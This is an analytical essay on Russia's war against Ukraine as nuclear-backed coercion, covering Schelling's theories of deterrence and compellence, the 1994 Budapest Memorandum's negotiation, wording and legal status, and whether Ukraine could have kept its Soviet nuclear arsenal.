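# Russia's War on Ukraine as Nuclear-Backed Coercion of a Non-Nuclear State

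## The war, its parties and the terms of nuclear coercion

Russia has been at war with Ukraine since February 2014, when its forces seized the Crimean peninsula, and has been trying to subdue the whole country since 24 February 2022. Russia and the United States own most of the world's nuclear weapons. Ukraine has had none since it gave up those the Soviet Union left on its territory, and in 1994 Russia and other states promised in writing to respect its borders. Nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in the war, but Russia's arsenal has mattered from the first day, mainly through its effect on governments that want to help Ukraine without fighting Russia.

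Nuclear-backed coercion is the use of conventional force or pressure on a state while nuclear weapons discourage others from intervening. It involves at least three parties. The attacker is the nuclear-armed state that uses force, here Russia. The target is the non-nuclear state it attacks, here Ukraine. A patron is a state that helps the target without fighting for it, as the United States, Britain, Germany and others have done with weapons, money, training and intelligence. Most patrons belong to NATO, whose members promise under Article 5 of its treaty to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Ukraine is not a member, so no NATO state had a treaty duty to defend it.

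Some analysts call the conflict a proxy war. Echevarria (2025), in *Weaponizing Risk*, a monograph for the US Army War College, calls Ukraine a de facto proxy of NATO but adds that Kyiv kept control over the direction of the war. It is safer to call NATO Ukraine's "patron", because the word implies help and some dependence but leaves open who makes the decisions.

### From independence to the talks of December 2026

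Ukraine became independent in 1991, as the Soviet Union broke apart, with part of the Soviet nuclear arsenal on its soil. On 5 December 1994 it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and signed the Budapest Memorandum with Russia, the United States and Britain. The three states gave Ukraine security assurances, pledging to respect its borders and refrain from using force against it, but they took on no duty to defend it. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

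In early 2014, Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, fled after mass protests, and Russian troops took Crimea. Moscow then stirred up separatist revolts in the Donbas, an industrial region in the east, and sent in regular forces that August, when Ukraine was regaining ground. President Vladimir Putin argued that the revolution had produced a new state, to which Russia's earlier promises did not apply. The two sides agreed to ceasefires in Minsk in 2014 and 2015, but fighting continued at a lower level. The United States and its allies responded with sanctions on Russia, and with training and some military aid for Ukraine. Echevarria argues that their policy was too weak to deter a full invasion because they were preparing for more of the limited, half-covert aggression they had just seen.

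Late in 2021 Russia massed troops near the border and demanded a treaty permanently barring Ukraine from NATO. American intelligence correctly concluded that Putin meant to invade, while a number of senior French and German officials thought the likely consequences would deter him. He attacked on 24 February 2022. Russia planned to take Kyiv within days and control the whole country within a few months, according to Chyba (2025) in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*. Ukrainian resistance, supported by Western intelligence and weapons, defeated this plan, and by early April Russian forces had pulled back from the capital. Talks in Belarus and Turkey that spring ended without a settlement. In the autumn Ukraine recaptured large areas in the north-east and south, Putin declared four more Ukrainian regions part of Russia, and Western governments took the danger of nuclear use more seriously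 than at any other time in the war. Slow ground fighting and heavy aerial bombardment have followed.

Negotiations resumed in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to the US presidency. Russia wants a smaller Ukrainian army, a bar on Ukraine joining NATO, and recognition of its annexations, including land it has never held. Ukraine wants a ceasefire and a security guarantee, meaning a commitment by others to help defend it if Russia attacks again. The latest round, in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026, produced a large prisoner exchange but no progress on a ceasefire, territory or guarantees, according to Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026). Meduza's *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026) reported that Davyd Arakhamia, a Ukrainian delegate, still thought a resolution possible before the new year. On 7 December the Kremlin's spokesman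 said that no further three-way round was planned for 2026, though he thought it too early to call the process stalled. American, European and Ukrainian officials had met online on 4 December to settle a common position, mainly on postwar guarantees. Russia was attacking Kyiv every day at the time, according to Fenbert's *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (2026).

### Deterrence, compellence and extended deterrence

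Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm to whoever takes it. Putin tried it on the morning of the invasion, when he warned any outside country that stood in Russia's way of "consequences such as they have never seen in their history." Stein (2023), in *Escalation Management in Ukraine*, reads the sentence as a thinly veiled nuclear threat. Putin demanded only that NATO governments stay out, which they could do without meeting a deadline, making a concession or publicly admitting that the threat had influenced them.

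Compellence is the use of threats or force to make someone stop, reverse or begin an action. The American economist Thomas Schelling coined the word because "coercion" also covers deterrence. Russia's bombing of Ukrainian cities is compellence to the extent that Moscow intends it to make Ukraine accept its terms. Putin set out such terms in June 2024, when he demanded that Ukraine hand over the unoccupied parts of the four regions and drop its plans to join NATO.

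Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, explained why compellence is usually harder than deterrence. A state that deters can set up its defences and wait, leaving the first move to the opponent. A state that compels has to act first and keep going until the opponent complies, so it must choose an action it can bear for that long. It has to set a deadline, or the opponent can delay indefinitely. It also has to make clear how much it wants, because "go back", unlike "stop where you are", leaves open how far.

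A threat gives the other side a choice only if complying ends the punishment, and an assurance that no further demands will follow is hard to make credible in advance. Schelling thought a long record of keeping one's word might be enough. Russia's record with Ukraine includes the pledges of 1994 and the Minsk ceasefires, so Ukrainians have good reason to doubt that giving up one region would stop Russia from taking another.

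Extended deterrence is a promise to defend another state, intended to deter attacks on it. NATO's eastern members have such a promise. Western arms reach Ukraine through their territory, and Chyba notes that Russia has chosen not to strike the supply lines there. He also cites Narva, an Estonian border city where 88 per cent of the people are ethnic Russians. In June 2022 Putin described it as land that Peter the Great had merely "returned" to Russia, but Russia has not attacked it. Chyba cautions that nuclear weapons may not be the reason, since Russia is already heavily committed in Ukraine and the prospect of a conventional war against a stronger alliance might restrain it even if nobody had nuclear weapons.

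Whether Ukraine ever had extended deterrence depends on how strictly the term is defined. Stein writes that Washington extended deterrence to Ukraine in the months before the invasion by repeatedly warning Russia of grave consequences, and that this deterrence failed. The United States did try to deter the attack, but it never promised to fight, so Ukraine never had extended deterrence under the narrower definition used here.

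### Three things Russia might want from its arsenal

People who disagree about whether Russia's nuclear coercion worked often have different aims in mind. Russia might want its nuclear weapons to keep foreign armies out of Ukraine, to limit the arms that Ukraine's supporters send, or to make Ukraine yield.

Russia wanted to keep NATO armies out of the war, which is deterrence in its simplest form, and no NATO state has joined the fighting. That alone does not show that nuclear weapons were the reason, since governments may have had little wish to fight for Ukraine anyway.

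Russia's nuclear threats appear to have partly succeeded in limiting Western arms deliveries. Chyba describes Russian nuclear references as an attempt to restrict the quantity and quality of Western aid and how Ukraine could use it. This aim combines deterrence and compellence. Discouraging a patron from sending a new type of missile is deterrence, but stopping shell deliveries already under way is closer to compellence, because the patron would have to visibly change what it is doing. One would therefore expect Russia to do better at delaying new types of weapon than at ending aid, which fits the findings of two careful studies. Stein concluded in 2023 that Russia had failed to stop Washington from expanding its assistance but had constrained the scope and pace of that assistance. Allison (2025), in *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine*, followed the public statements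 of all sides up to January 2025 and reached much the same conclusion.

Russia is trying to compel Ukraine, its target, to yield, and nuclear weapons are poorly suited to compellence. Schelling observed that a large bomb is of little use for making somebody move, because the victim does not believe the threat until the bomb goes off, and by then the damage is done. Ukraine has continued to refuse Russia's terms through more than four years of full-scale war.

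The arsenal can still help Russia against Ukraine indirectly. If it keeps other armies out of the war and slows the supply of weapons, Ukraine has less help against the conventional forces Russia uses to coerce it. The political scientist Mark Bell, whom Chyba quotes, calls nuclear weapons "a shield behind which Russia can engage in aggression." Scholars of the Cold War called the general problem the stability-instability paradox, in which violence short of all-out war becomes safer for nuclear powers when they are confident that none of them will start an all-out war.

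Writers who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether nuclear coercion worked. One can cite Kyiv's defiance to argue that it failed, and another can cite the absence of NATO troops to argue that it succeeded.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

A state that has nuclear weapons, or allies with them, has reason to treat a nuclear threat as a bluff, because carrying it out could bring a reply that destroys the country that made it. Schelling (1980), in *Strategy with a Random Ingredient*, part of a book first published in 1960, described a way around this, which he called the threat that leaves something to chance. The threatener takes steps that make nuclear war more likely whether he chooses it or not, because "the final decision is not altogether under the threatener's control." He therefore need not convince anyone that he would choose such a war. A false alarm, a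 commander's panic or one side's misreading of the other's intentions could set it off.

One of his illustrations is a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver floors the accelerator and says he will kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker would not believe him at a safe speed, but at a reckless speed the car may crash whether or not the driver wants to die. The driver runs the same risk as the hitchhiker from the moment he speeds up, so he needs a speed that frightens the hitchhiker but that he can endure himself for a minute or two.

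A threat that creates some risk of general war is less dangerous to make than a threat of certain war, because the risk can be kept small. A government that says it will fight and is ignored must either fight or lose its credibility. If it instead creates a one-in-twenty chance of general war and the opponent carries on, the odds are still nineteen to one that both survive. Schelling expected this method to appeal most to the side in danger of losing a limited war.

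Verbal threats do not raise the risk much unless someone also acts in a way that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control. Chyba interprets Russia's transfer of tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons for battlefield use, to Belarus as such an act. It added little to what Russia could already do, but it created another chance of use by mistake. Stein thinks Russia has followed Schelling's strategy only weakly. Some of the danger exists regardless of strategy, because a large war next to NATO's borders brings stray missiles and misread radar tracks.

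The absence of nuclear use so far does not prove that Russia's threats were empty, as many people argue. Ukraine's patrons have crossed one Russian red line after another (a red line being an action that a state says would bring a severe response), but as Schelling argued, surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. A long run of safe steps is better evidence than a single one, but only about steps of the same kind, and Stein warns that leaders who have been lucky or skilful early on may become overconfident. However, the same outcome would be unsurprising whether the risk had been 5 per cent or nil, so anyone who cites chance as a reason to withhold a weapon ought to be able to describe how that weapon might lead to disaster.

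### Why a patron may give way first

Both sides share the danger in such a contest, and the outcome depends a good deal on how much each wants what is in dispute. Schelling expresses this mathematically with a simple game. Suppose a government gets 0 if it complies with a threat. If it ignores the threat, it gains 1 if it avoids disaster and loses X if disaster follows. With a probability *p* of disaster, ignoring the threat is worth (1 − *p*) − *pX* on average, so complying is better when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + X).

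The risk each side can accept depends on how bad a nuclear war would be relative to the value of success in Ukraine. If the war would be 99 times as bad for a patron as success would be good, the patron should stop when the risk passes 1 per cent. If the attacker values Ukraine so highly that the war would be only 9 times as bad as success would be good, it can accept a risk of up to 10 per cent. At a shared risk of 5 per cent, the patron backs off and the attacker does not, even though the war would hurt them equally. These numbers are invented, and no government can calculate its own, but the mechanism does not depend on the exact values or require the attacker to be the stronger side.

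Schelling made the same point with two cases. At the start of *The Art of Commitment*, he wrote that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt American troops would defend France. When the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, the West did not think itself the weaker party, but it stayed out because Hungary did not seem worth the risk.

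For the United States, the stakes in Ukraine in 2022 were closer to those in Hungary than to those in France, let alone California. Stein writes that Russia felt its interests in Ukraine were far more directly engaged than those of the United States and NATO. Chyba puts Russian casualties since then at up to a million. Echevarria concludes that NATO reasonably matched risk to interest in acting cautiously. He rejects the charge of self-deterrence, a critical term for restraint that supposedly comes from a patron's own exaggerated fear. He argues that if Western leaders held back because of Putin's warnings, then Russian deterrence worked. Allison accepts that the dangers were new and real, but finds American policy overcautious, certainly from early 2023, with serious consequences for Ukraine.

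The explanation from stakes can easily become circular, because an analyst may infer that a government cared little from the fact that it gave way, and then use that inference to explain why it gave way. Stakes also change. Stein points out that leaders sometimes learn what they want only by acting, and a patron that has spent years and a great deal of money on Ukraine may have more to lose there than it did at the start.

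Ukraine has more at stake than Russia because its survival as a state is in question. The imbalance in stakes that helps Russia against Ukraine's patrons therefore works against it when it tries to make Ukraine yield. But Ukraine depends on those patrons for many of its weapons, and they decide what to send based on the risk they themselves are willing to run.

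## What the Budapest Memorandum promised and how it failed

Ukraine was already looking for outside protection when it agreed to disarm. As the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had on its soil 176 intercontinental missiles, 44 strategic bombers and about 1,900 warheads for them, as well as some 2,500 tactical warheads. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2016), a history of the disarmament talks by an American diplomat who took part in them, gives these figures. Ukraine did not fully control the weapons, but it could delay their removal, which gave it bargaining power.

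### What Ukraine asked for and what it got

James Baker, the US secretary of state, wanted only one nuclear power to emerge from the Soviet collapse. He also wanted to save START I, a 1991 treaty to cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, which was at risk because the Soviet forces were now spread across four countries. On 23 May 1992, he and representatives of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed the Lisbon Protocol. The four successor states took on the Soviet Union's obligations under START I, and all except Russia agreed to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time". Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, promised in a separate letter to eliminate all nuclear weapons on Ukrainian territory within seven years. Russia's parliament later insisted that START I could not take effect until the other three had joined the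 NPT, so Ukraine could delay START I by staying out of the NPT.

In return, Kyiv wanted protection for its borders, payment for the uranium in the warheads, money to dismantle the missiles and bombers, and a say in how the dismantling would proceed. Protection was the hardest to get. *Filling the Security Void of the Budapest Memorandum* (Soldatenko, 2025), by a Ukrainian lawyer, describes a treaty drafted by Ukrainian diplomats under which the parties would consult to help Ukraine remove a threat to its borders and would impose sanctions on the state responsible. Ukrainian archive documents introduced in *Security for Disarmament* (Budjeryn, 2018) show how earnestly Kyiv sought a legally binding American commitment in 1992 and 1993. In Washington in July 1993, Deputy Foreign Minister Borys Tarasyuk proposed a treaty on guarantees, which American officials firmly opposed.

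Baker feared that if Ukraine got a special pledge, every other former Soviet state would ask for one. Neither he nor the later Clinton administration wanted a treaty that had to go to the Senate. Soldatenko adds that Washington prioritised cooperation with Moscow, which did not want strong Western commitments in what it considered its own neighbourhood. James Timbie, a State Department adviser, suggested putting existing American promises into one document addressed to Ukraine. Ukraine would receive an American pledge against nuclear attack by joining the NPT, and the United States had already promised to respect the borders of all signatories of the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 agreement on European security. Baker accepted the idea because it created no new obligations.

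Russia and Ukraine first tried to settle the rest between themselves, but the deal their presidents announced at Massandra, in Crimea, in September 1993 soon collapsed. Relations were poor. In July the Russian parliament had voted unanimously to declare Sevastopol, Crimea's main port, a Russian city. In November the Ukrainian parliament, the Rada, ratified START I on conditions that would have required Ukraine to give up only 42 per cent of the warheads. The United States then took a direct part in the negotiations, and on 14 January 1994 Bill Clinton, Boris Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow.

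Under this agreement Ukraine would send its strategic warheads to Russia, and Russia would compensate Ukraine for their uranium with fuel rods for Ukrainian nuclear power stations. In the first ten months Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads, and Russia would send rods containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to get the deliveries started and promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling. In private letters, Kravchuk accepted a deadline of 1 June 1996 for transferring the last warhead, and Yeltsin agreed to compensate Ukraine for the tactical weapons that Russia had removed in 1992. The two governments soon agreed that Russia would write off $400 million to $520 million of Ukrainian debt in compensation for the tactical weapons.

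Kravchuk had second thoughts two days before the signing. Clinton, who had stopped in Kyiv on his way to Moscow, told him that backing out risked serious damage to relations with the United States, and Kravchuk gave way. Pifer thinks the agreement met the minimum needs of all three countries. Soldatenko thinks that American and Russian pressure, on top of an economic crisis, forced Ukraine to accept weak security terms. Both can be right, because Ukraine got good terms on fuel, debt and aid but poor ones on protection. By March 1994 the United States planned $700 million in assistance, but it would not promise to fight for Ukraine.

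Leonid Kuchma, who beat Kravchuk in that summer's election, also obtained a clause obliging the signatories to consult. On 16 November the Rada voted 301 to 8 to join the NPT, but its resolution described Ukraine as an owner of nuclear weapons. Russia objected that an owner could not join as a non-nuclear state. Diplomats settled on a covering note stating Ukraine's non-nuclear status, and agreed its wording only hours before the ceremony in Budapest on 5 December. France and China gave Ukraine separate pledges.

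### The six paragraphs

The *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (United Nations, 1994) has a preamble that mentions Ukraine's commitment to eliminate its nuclear weapons, followed by six numbered paragraphs.

Under paragraph 1, Russia, Britain and the United States must respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders at all times. Soldatenko points out that Russia had never before recognised Ukraine's 1991 borders, including Crimea, without qualification. Each state promised to respect the borders itself, but none promised to make the others do so. In an earlier draft, now in the National Security Archive, the three states also recognised that borders could change only peacefully and by consent, but the final text omits this.

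Paragraph 2 forbids the same three states from threatening or using force against Ukraine's territorial integrity or political independence. They also promise never to use their weapons against Ukraine except in self-defence or as the UN Charter otherwise allows. This duty is also permanent and repeats a ban that already binds every UN member.

Paragraph 3 bars the three states from using economic pressure to bend Ukraine's exercise of its sovereign rights to their own interests. This commitment also applies without a trigger, but a breach depends on motive, which is hard to prove. For example, Russia sometimes reduced gas deliveries in the early 1990s when Ukraine owed it a great deal of money, and a supplier can always say that it only wants its bills paid.

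Only paragraph 4 mentions help for Ukraine. It requires the three states to seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine becomes the victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used". An invasion with tanks and conventional missiles does not meet this condition. Some of Russia's nuclear threats since 2022 might, although Russia has directed many of them at Ukraine's backers. Even then, the three states would only have to ask the Council to act, and Russia, as a permanent member, could veto any proposal. The clause is therefore useless against Russia, the state Ukraine most feared. It comes from a Security Council resolution of June 1968 that was meant to reassure countries joining the NPT in general and is reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Security Assurances* (2026).

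In paragraph 5, the three states promise not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine or any other non-nuclear member of the NPT, unless that country attacks one of them, its forces or its allies "in association or alliance with a nuclear weapon state". Russia could try to stretch this exception to cover Ukrainian strikes on its territory with American or British missiles. Ukraine would reply that it is defending itself against an attack that Russia began.

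Under Paragraph 6, all four signatories, including Ukraine, "will consult" if a situation raises a question about any of the other commitments. The clause is easy to trigger, but it sets no deadline, provides no procedure if a signatory stays away, and does not require a decision. Consultation was also the only promise that Ukraine did not already have from another document. None of the six paragraphs commits anyone to arm Ukraine, impose sanctions on an attacker or send troops.

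### "Assurances" and "guarantees"

The memorandum's English title refers to security "assurances", while the Russian and Ukrainian titles use words that mean "guarantees". American officials insisted on "assurances" because "guarantees" suggested the kind of commitment that the United States gives its NATO allies. Pifer told Newsweek that early in 1994 he had instructions to get the Russian and Ukrainian delegations to confirm, on the record, that their word meant no more than "assurance" does in English (Averre, 2026, *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can’t Make Same Mistake with Putin*). Washington wanted to avoid any hint that it might send forces.

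When the Ukrainians asked what Washington would do if Russia broke its word, the Americans said they would not send the 82nd Airborne, a division of paratroopers, but would "do things". The two sides never really discussed what those things would be.

According to Pifer's own history, the understanding he obtained covers the Trilateral Statement of January 1994, not the memorandum signed eleven months later. But the assurances in the two documents are much the same, so Ukraine's diplomats can have had little doubt about what the Americans meant in December.

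Pifer writes that Russian and Ukrainian use one word for both "guarantees" and "assurances". Soldatenko disagrees, giving *zavereniya* in Russian and *zapevnennya* in Ukrainian as ordinary words for "assurances". If he is right, the negotiators could have used the weaker term in all three languages and chose not to. He suggests they used the stronger word because it helped satisfy the Rada, which had made joining the NPT conditional on "security guarantees" in an "international legal document". Members of parliament could then believe they were getting guarantees, although Ukraine's diplomats knew the Americans had offered only assurances.

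Kuchma told Averre that he would never have signed a document doomed to fail. He said that Ukraine had to trust established rules, that he did not doubt Yeltsin's friendliness, and that he could not have foreseen how Russia would change under Putin. Pifer said that the Americans had not worked out a response to a violation because they were dealing with Yeltsin, who accepted Ukraine's right to exist within its 1991 borders.

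This explains the vagueness but does not fully excuse it. The Ukrainians had asked about a Russian breach because they thought one was possible, and the Russian parliament had claimed Sevastopol the year before. Soldatenko quotes Strobe Talbott, later one of the chief American negotiators, as saying in 1992 that no state needed security guarantees against Russia more than Ukraine did. Few people in 1994 expected a full invasion, but several had noticed the danger, and trust in one Russian president was a poor basis for promises with no end date. Kuchma now wants any new arrangement to specify who does what, and in which circumstances.

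### Whether the memorandum is legally binding

Russia has argued since 2014 that the memorandum is not an international treaty. The United States took a similar position in 2013. When Belarus, which holds a parallel memorandum, complained that American sanctions amounted to economic coercion, the American embassy in Minsk replied that the document was not legally binding.

Good evidence supports this view. State Department lawyers chose the English wording to keep the commitments political, and most of the commitments only "reaffirm" older promises. Robert Lawless, a law professor at West Point, argues that the memorandum is a set of separate commitments by Russia, Britain and the United States rather than an agreement.

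Soldatenko first answers Lawless on whether the Budapest Memorandum is an agreement. All four states accepted the duty to consult, and the preamble connects the assurances to Ukraine's disarmament. In a 2014 joint statement with Ukraine, the United States and Britain called the memorandum an agreement setting out obligations in return for Ukraine's nuclear weapons.

His argument that the memorandum may also be binding relies partly on an International Court of Justice ruling in a case between Qatar and Bahrain. Five months before the Budapest ceremony, the court held that the minutes of a meeting were a binding agreement because they listed commitments, whatever the parties had intended. He also points to the Ukrainian text, which is as valid as the English one. It ends by saying that the memorandum "enters into force" upon signature, wording the court has treated as a sign of a binding agreement.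 The English version has the weaker "become applicable", and the Russian follows the English.

Another difference between the languages supports his view that the status is unclear. The English text uses "obligation" only in paragraph 2, where the UN Charter already binds everyone, and "commitment" in the other paragraphs containing the three states' promises. The Russian and Ukrainian texts use a single word for both, so they lose the distinction that American lawyers carefully drew in English.

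Some of Soldatenko's evidence is weaker. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations in October 2014, and neither Washington nor London publicly objected, but registering it after the loss of Crimea shows little about what the parties intended twenty years earlier. He acknowledges that registration does not settle the question, and that another tribunal, in a case about the South China Sea, treated reaffirmations of earlier promises as a sign that a document was not binding. He concludes that the nuclear states deliberately left the memorandum's status ambiguous so that the Rada could see it as a legal document and they could later deny that it was one.

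Even if the memorandum is legally binding, the United States and Britain have no duty under it to defend Ukraine, because they never promised to. Russia's use of force is illegal under the UN Charter either way. The memorandum's legal status matters most for the promise to consult, which was new, and for how seriously other governments take a breach.

### Russia's refusal to consult, and its defences

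In 2003, when Russia and Ukraine quarrelled over Tuzla, a small island near Crimea, American diplomats helped calm the dispute. Soldatenko credits the consultation mechanism, though by other accounts Kyiv decided not to invoke the memorandum formally. In 2009 Russia and the United States jointly confirmed that the assurances would outlast START I, which was about to expire.

Russian troops began seizing sites in Crimea in late February 2014. On 1 March the Rada appealed to the other signatories, and within days American, British and Ukrainian officials arranged a consultation in Paris, which Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, declined to attend. *Budapest Memorandum at 25*, Budjeryn and Bunn's (2020) summary of a Harvard conference, recounts that the United States and Britain also took the matter to the Security Council, where Russia vetoed a resolution on Crimea. The General Assembly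 backed Ukraine's territorial integrity by a large majority but could not make Russia leave.

Russia has offered several defences that are hard to reconcile. Putin's claim that Ukraine became a new state in 2014 conflicts with the ordinary rule that a state keeps its rights and obligations when its government changes. It is also inconsistent with Moscow's defence of its troop movements in Crimea, which cited existing agreements with Ukraine. On Putin's theory, Russia had made those agreements with a state that no longer existed.

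Lavrov said in 2016 that Russia had never violated the memorandum because it contained only one obligation, not to attack Ukraine with nuclear weapons. He was wrong, because the memorandum's first three paragraphs contain obligations that are not specific to nuclear weapons.

The Russian government also said that it had never promised to keep any part of Ukraine's population in the country against its will. That is true, but it had promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against them. Russian troops had taken control of Crimea before the referendum of 16 March, and the ballot gave voters no option to keep the peninsula's existing status.

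Moscow accused Washington of breaking the memorandum first, by instigating a coup. Even if true, the accusation would not have entitled Russia to annex territory. Russia could have raised it at the consultation in Paris that Lavrov declined to attend.

Ukraine asked for consultations again in November 2018, after Russia fired on and captured three of its naval vessels near the Kerch Strait. On 19 February 2022, with Russian troops massed along the border, President Volodymyr Zelensky told the Munich Security Conference that Kyiv had tried and failed three times since 2014 to convene the signatories, and was about to try again. He said that if the talks did not take place, or brought Ukraine no security, Ukraine would have every right to believe that the memorandum was not working and that all the package decisions of 1994 were in doubt. This was a warning about Ukraine's non-nuclear status,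 but he did not say that Ukraine would build a bomb. Putin cited the warning to support his claim that Ukraine might acquire nuclear weapons, and invaded five days after the speech.

On the memorandum's thirtieth anniversary, Zelensky said it "has not worked for a single day", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Zelenskyy* (2024). Russia respected Ukraine's borders for almost twenty years after signing, but there is little evidence that the memorandum was the reason.

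### Whether the United States and Britain also broke their word

Russia broke paragraphs 1 and 2 when it seized Crimea, and again on a far larger scale in 2022. It also refused the consultations that paragraph 6 required. The usual complaint against the United States and Britain is that they did too little to help Ukraine.

The memorandum's text gives this complaint little support. The United States and Britain held the consultation in 2014 without Russia, and they went to the Security Council although paragraph 4 did not require it for a conventional attack. Budjeryn and Bunn conclude that they fulfilled the letter of the memorandum. Aberystwyth University's *Ukraine peace deal will hinge on security guarantees* (2025) recounts the sanctions and military aid that followed, which went beyond anything the two countries had promised in writing. The consultations that Kyiv requested in 2022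 are a harder case. Zelensky says that Kyiv's calls went unanswered, and a state that "will consult" should at least attend. But American and British officials were in constant contact with Kyiv that winter, and a formal meeting would hardly have stopped the invasion.

The complaint is stronger as a moral and political one. American diplomats had told the Ukrainians orally that the United States would take a strong interest and respond if Russia broke the agreement. Tarasyuk and Pifer, who had negotiated on opposite sides, agreed at the Harvard conference in 2019 that the spirit of the memorandum bound Washington to take a keen interest in Ukraine's security. Both thought the United States and Europe should have done more, before 2014 as well as after. Nobody had defined what a response would be, so it is impossible to derive from the promise how much more they should have done. Clinton expressed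 regret in 2023 for his part in the deal. On 5 December 2026 he wrote that Ukraine had kept its side and had every right to expect the others to keep theirs, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026).

*From Budapest to Donbas* (2025), an opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, accuses the United States of breaking a legal obligation with President Trump's peace plan of that year. Proposing that Ukraine give up land does not in itself violate the memorandum, because Ukraine is free to agree to new borders. But the United States promised to respect Ukraine's existing borders, and recognizing Russia's annexations against Ukraine's will would be hard to reconcile with that promise. Using economic threats to extract Ukraine's consent could violate paragraph 3.

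## Whether Ukraine could have kept the weapons, and what other states concluded

Since 2014 many people, in Ukraine and elsewhere, have argued that Russia would not have invaded if Ukraine had kept its nuclear weapons. This argument assumes that Ukraine could have turned the arsenal it inherited into a force it could fire, and that such a force would have stopped Russia. *Was Ukraine's Nuclear Disarmament a Blunder?* (Budjeryn, 2016) calls the popular story of the disarmament "a facile narrative that omits important facts".

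### What Ukraine held and who could fire it

Ukraine inherited the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, count 130 SS-19 intercontinental missiles with six warheads each and 46 SS-24s with ten each, for a total of 1,240 warheads. The missiles were in silos near Khmelnytskyi in the west and Pervomaisk in the centre. The nuclear cruise missiles for the 44 bombers are harder to count, and Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, gives a range from 588 to more than 1,000. The tactical weapons were gone by mid-1992, so the question of whether Ukraine could have kept its arsenal is mainly about the missiles and bombers.

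Ukraine gradually gained physical custody of much of the arsenal. In April 1992 President Kravchuk claimed "administrative" control of the strategic forces, which meant running everything except command and launch. By mid-1993 the guards at the four central warhead stores had sworn loyalty to Ukraine, although the top missile commanders kept their Soviet oath until early 1994.

Moscow kept the power to launch the missiles. According to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's official history, which the Cato Institute quotes, the launch codes stayed in underground command centres in Ukraine, but nobody denied Moscow's authority over their use. Formally, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had to agree on any launch over a special telephone line. Yeltsin allegedly signed a secret decree that let him skip the call in an emergency.

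Kravchuk wanted to be able to stop a launch from Ukrainian soil, because Ukrainians would suffer the retaliation. In April 1992 the head of a Kharkiv firm that designed missile guidance systems told him that a "blocking button" would need Russia's consent. Kravchuk settled for an exchange of codes with the general commanding the missile army in Ukraine. The arrangement worked only if the general chose to consult him before obeying Moscow.

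The bombers were easier to take over. Their weapons were stored about a mile from the runways, and the Ukrainian air force reportedly had custody of both the bombers and the weapons. The cruise missiles had coded locks, but Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, dismissed these as "just gimmicks designed to buy time".

### What an independent deterrent would have needed

By estimates from the early 1990s, Ukraine needed six to eighteen months to gain control over launches. Sinovets and Budjeryn think it was better equipped to do this than people usually assume. Pivdenmash, a factory in what is now Dnipro, had built the SS-24s, and firms in Kharkiv had made both guidance systems for another Soviet missile and the devices that blocked unauthorised launches.

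Range was a more awkward problem, because the Soviet Union had built these missiles to hit the United States. The SS-24 could not strike anything closer than 2,700 kilometres, so it could have threatened cities in Siberia but not Moscow. The SS-19 had been tested at ranges of about 1,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from Khmelnytskyi to Moscow. But it ran on toxic, corrosive fuel, Ukraine did not manufacture it, and its service life was due to end in 1998. Ukrainian politicians who wanted to keep some missiles nearly always meant the SS-24s, which were poorly suited to deterring Russia.

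The Ukrainian foreign ministry also expected the warheads to expire within five to ten years. It calculated that reprocessing their nuclear material after that would cost $400 million to $500 million a year. Ukraine depended on Russia to service the warheads, although it had some leverage because Russia depended on Ukraine's Pivdenmash plant to service some of its own missiles.

Ukraine had uranium mines and about 300 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but no plant to enrich more, separate plutonium or make warheads. In mid-1993 its space agency estimated that a new guidance system for the SS-24s, an enrichment plant and a warhead factory would together cost $3 billion. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Ukrainian scientists concluded that year that they could start producing centrifuges and enriching uranium in five to seven years. On these figures the programme was barely possible,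 since new material might have been ready as the old warheads expired, but only if Ukraine started at once, never ran out of money and met no interference.

An attempt to keep the weapons would almost certainly have met interference. Ukraine had hyperinflation and needed loans from the International Monetary Fund, where the United States had the most influence. Russia supplied the fuel for nuclear power stations that provided about 30 per cent of Ukraine's energy. In February 1993 the foreign ministry advised Ukraine's leaders that the benefits of keeping the weapons were doubtful and that the international consequences would be overwhelmingly negative. That July it warned of isolation and sanctions.

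### Mearsheimer's case and the objections to it

In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993), John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that Washington should drop its opposition and help Ukraine become a nuclear power. He expected that Russia and Ukraine were likely to clash because they shared a long, unprotected border and a bitter history, they disputed Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet, and some 11.5 million Russians lived in Ukraine. He was right about the clash, though many Western officials were more hopeful at the time.

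He then argued that only nuclear weapons could protect Ukraine, because Russia was about three times as powerful and no Western state would offer a meaningful guarantee. He thought the Ukrainian army might resist doggedly but would eventually lose. He was right about the guarantee but has so far been too pessimistic about the army. Ukraine has, however, had a great deal of foreign help in the fighting since 2022.

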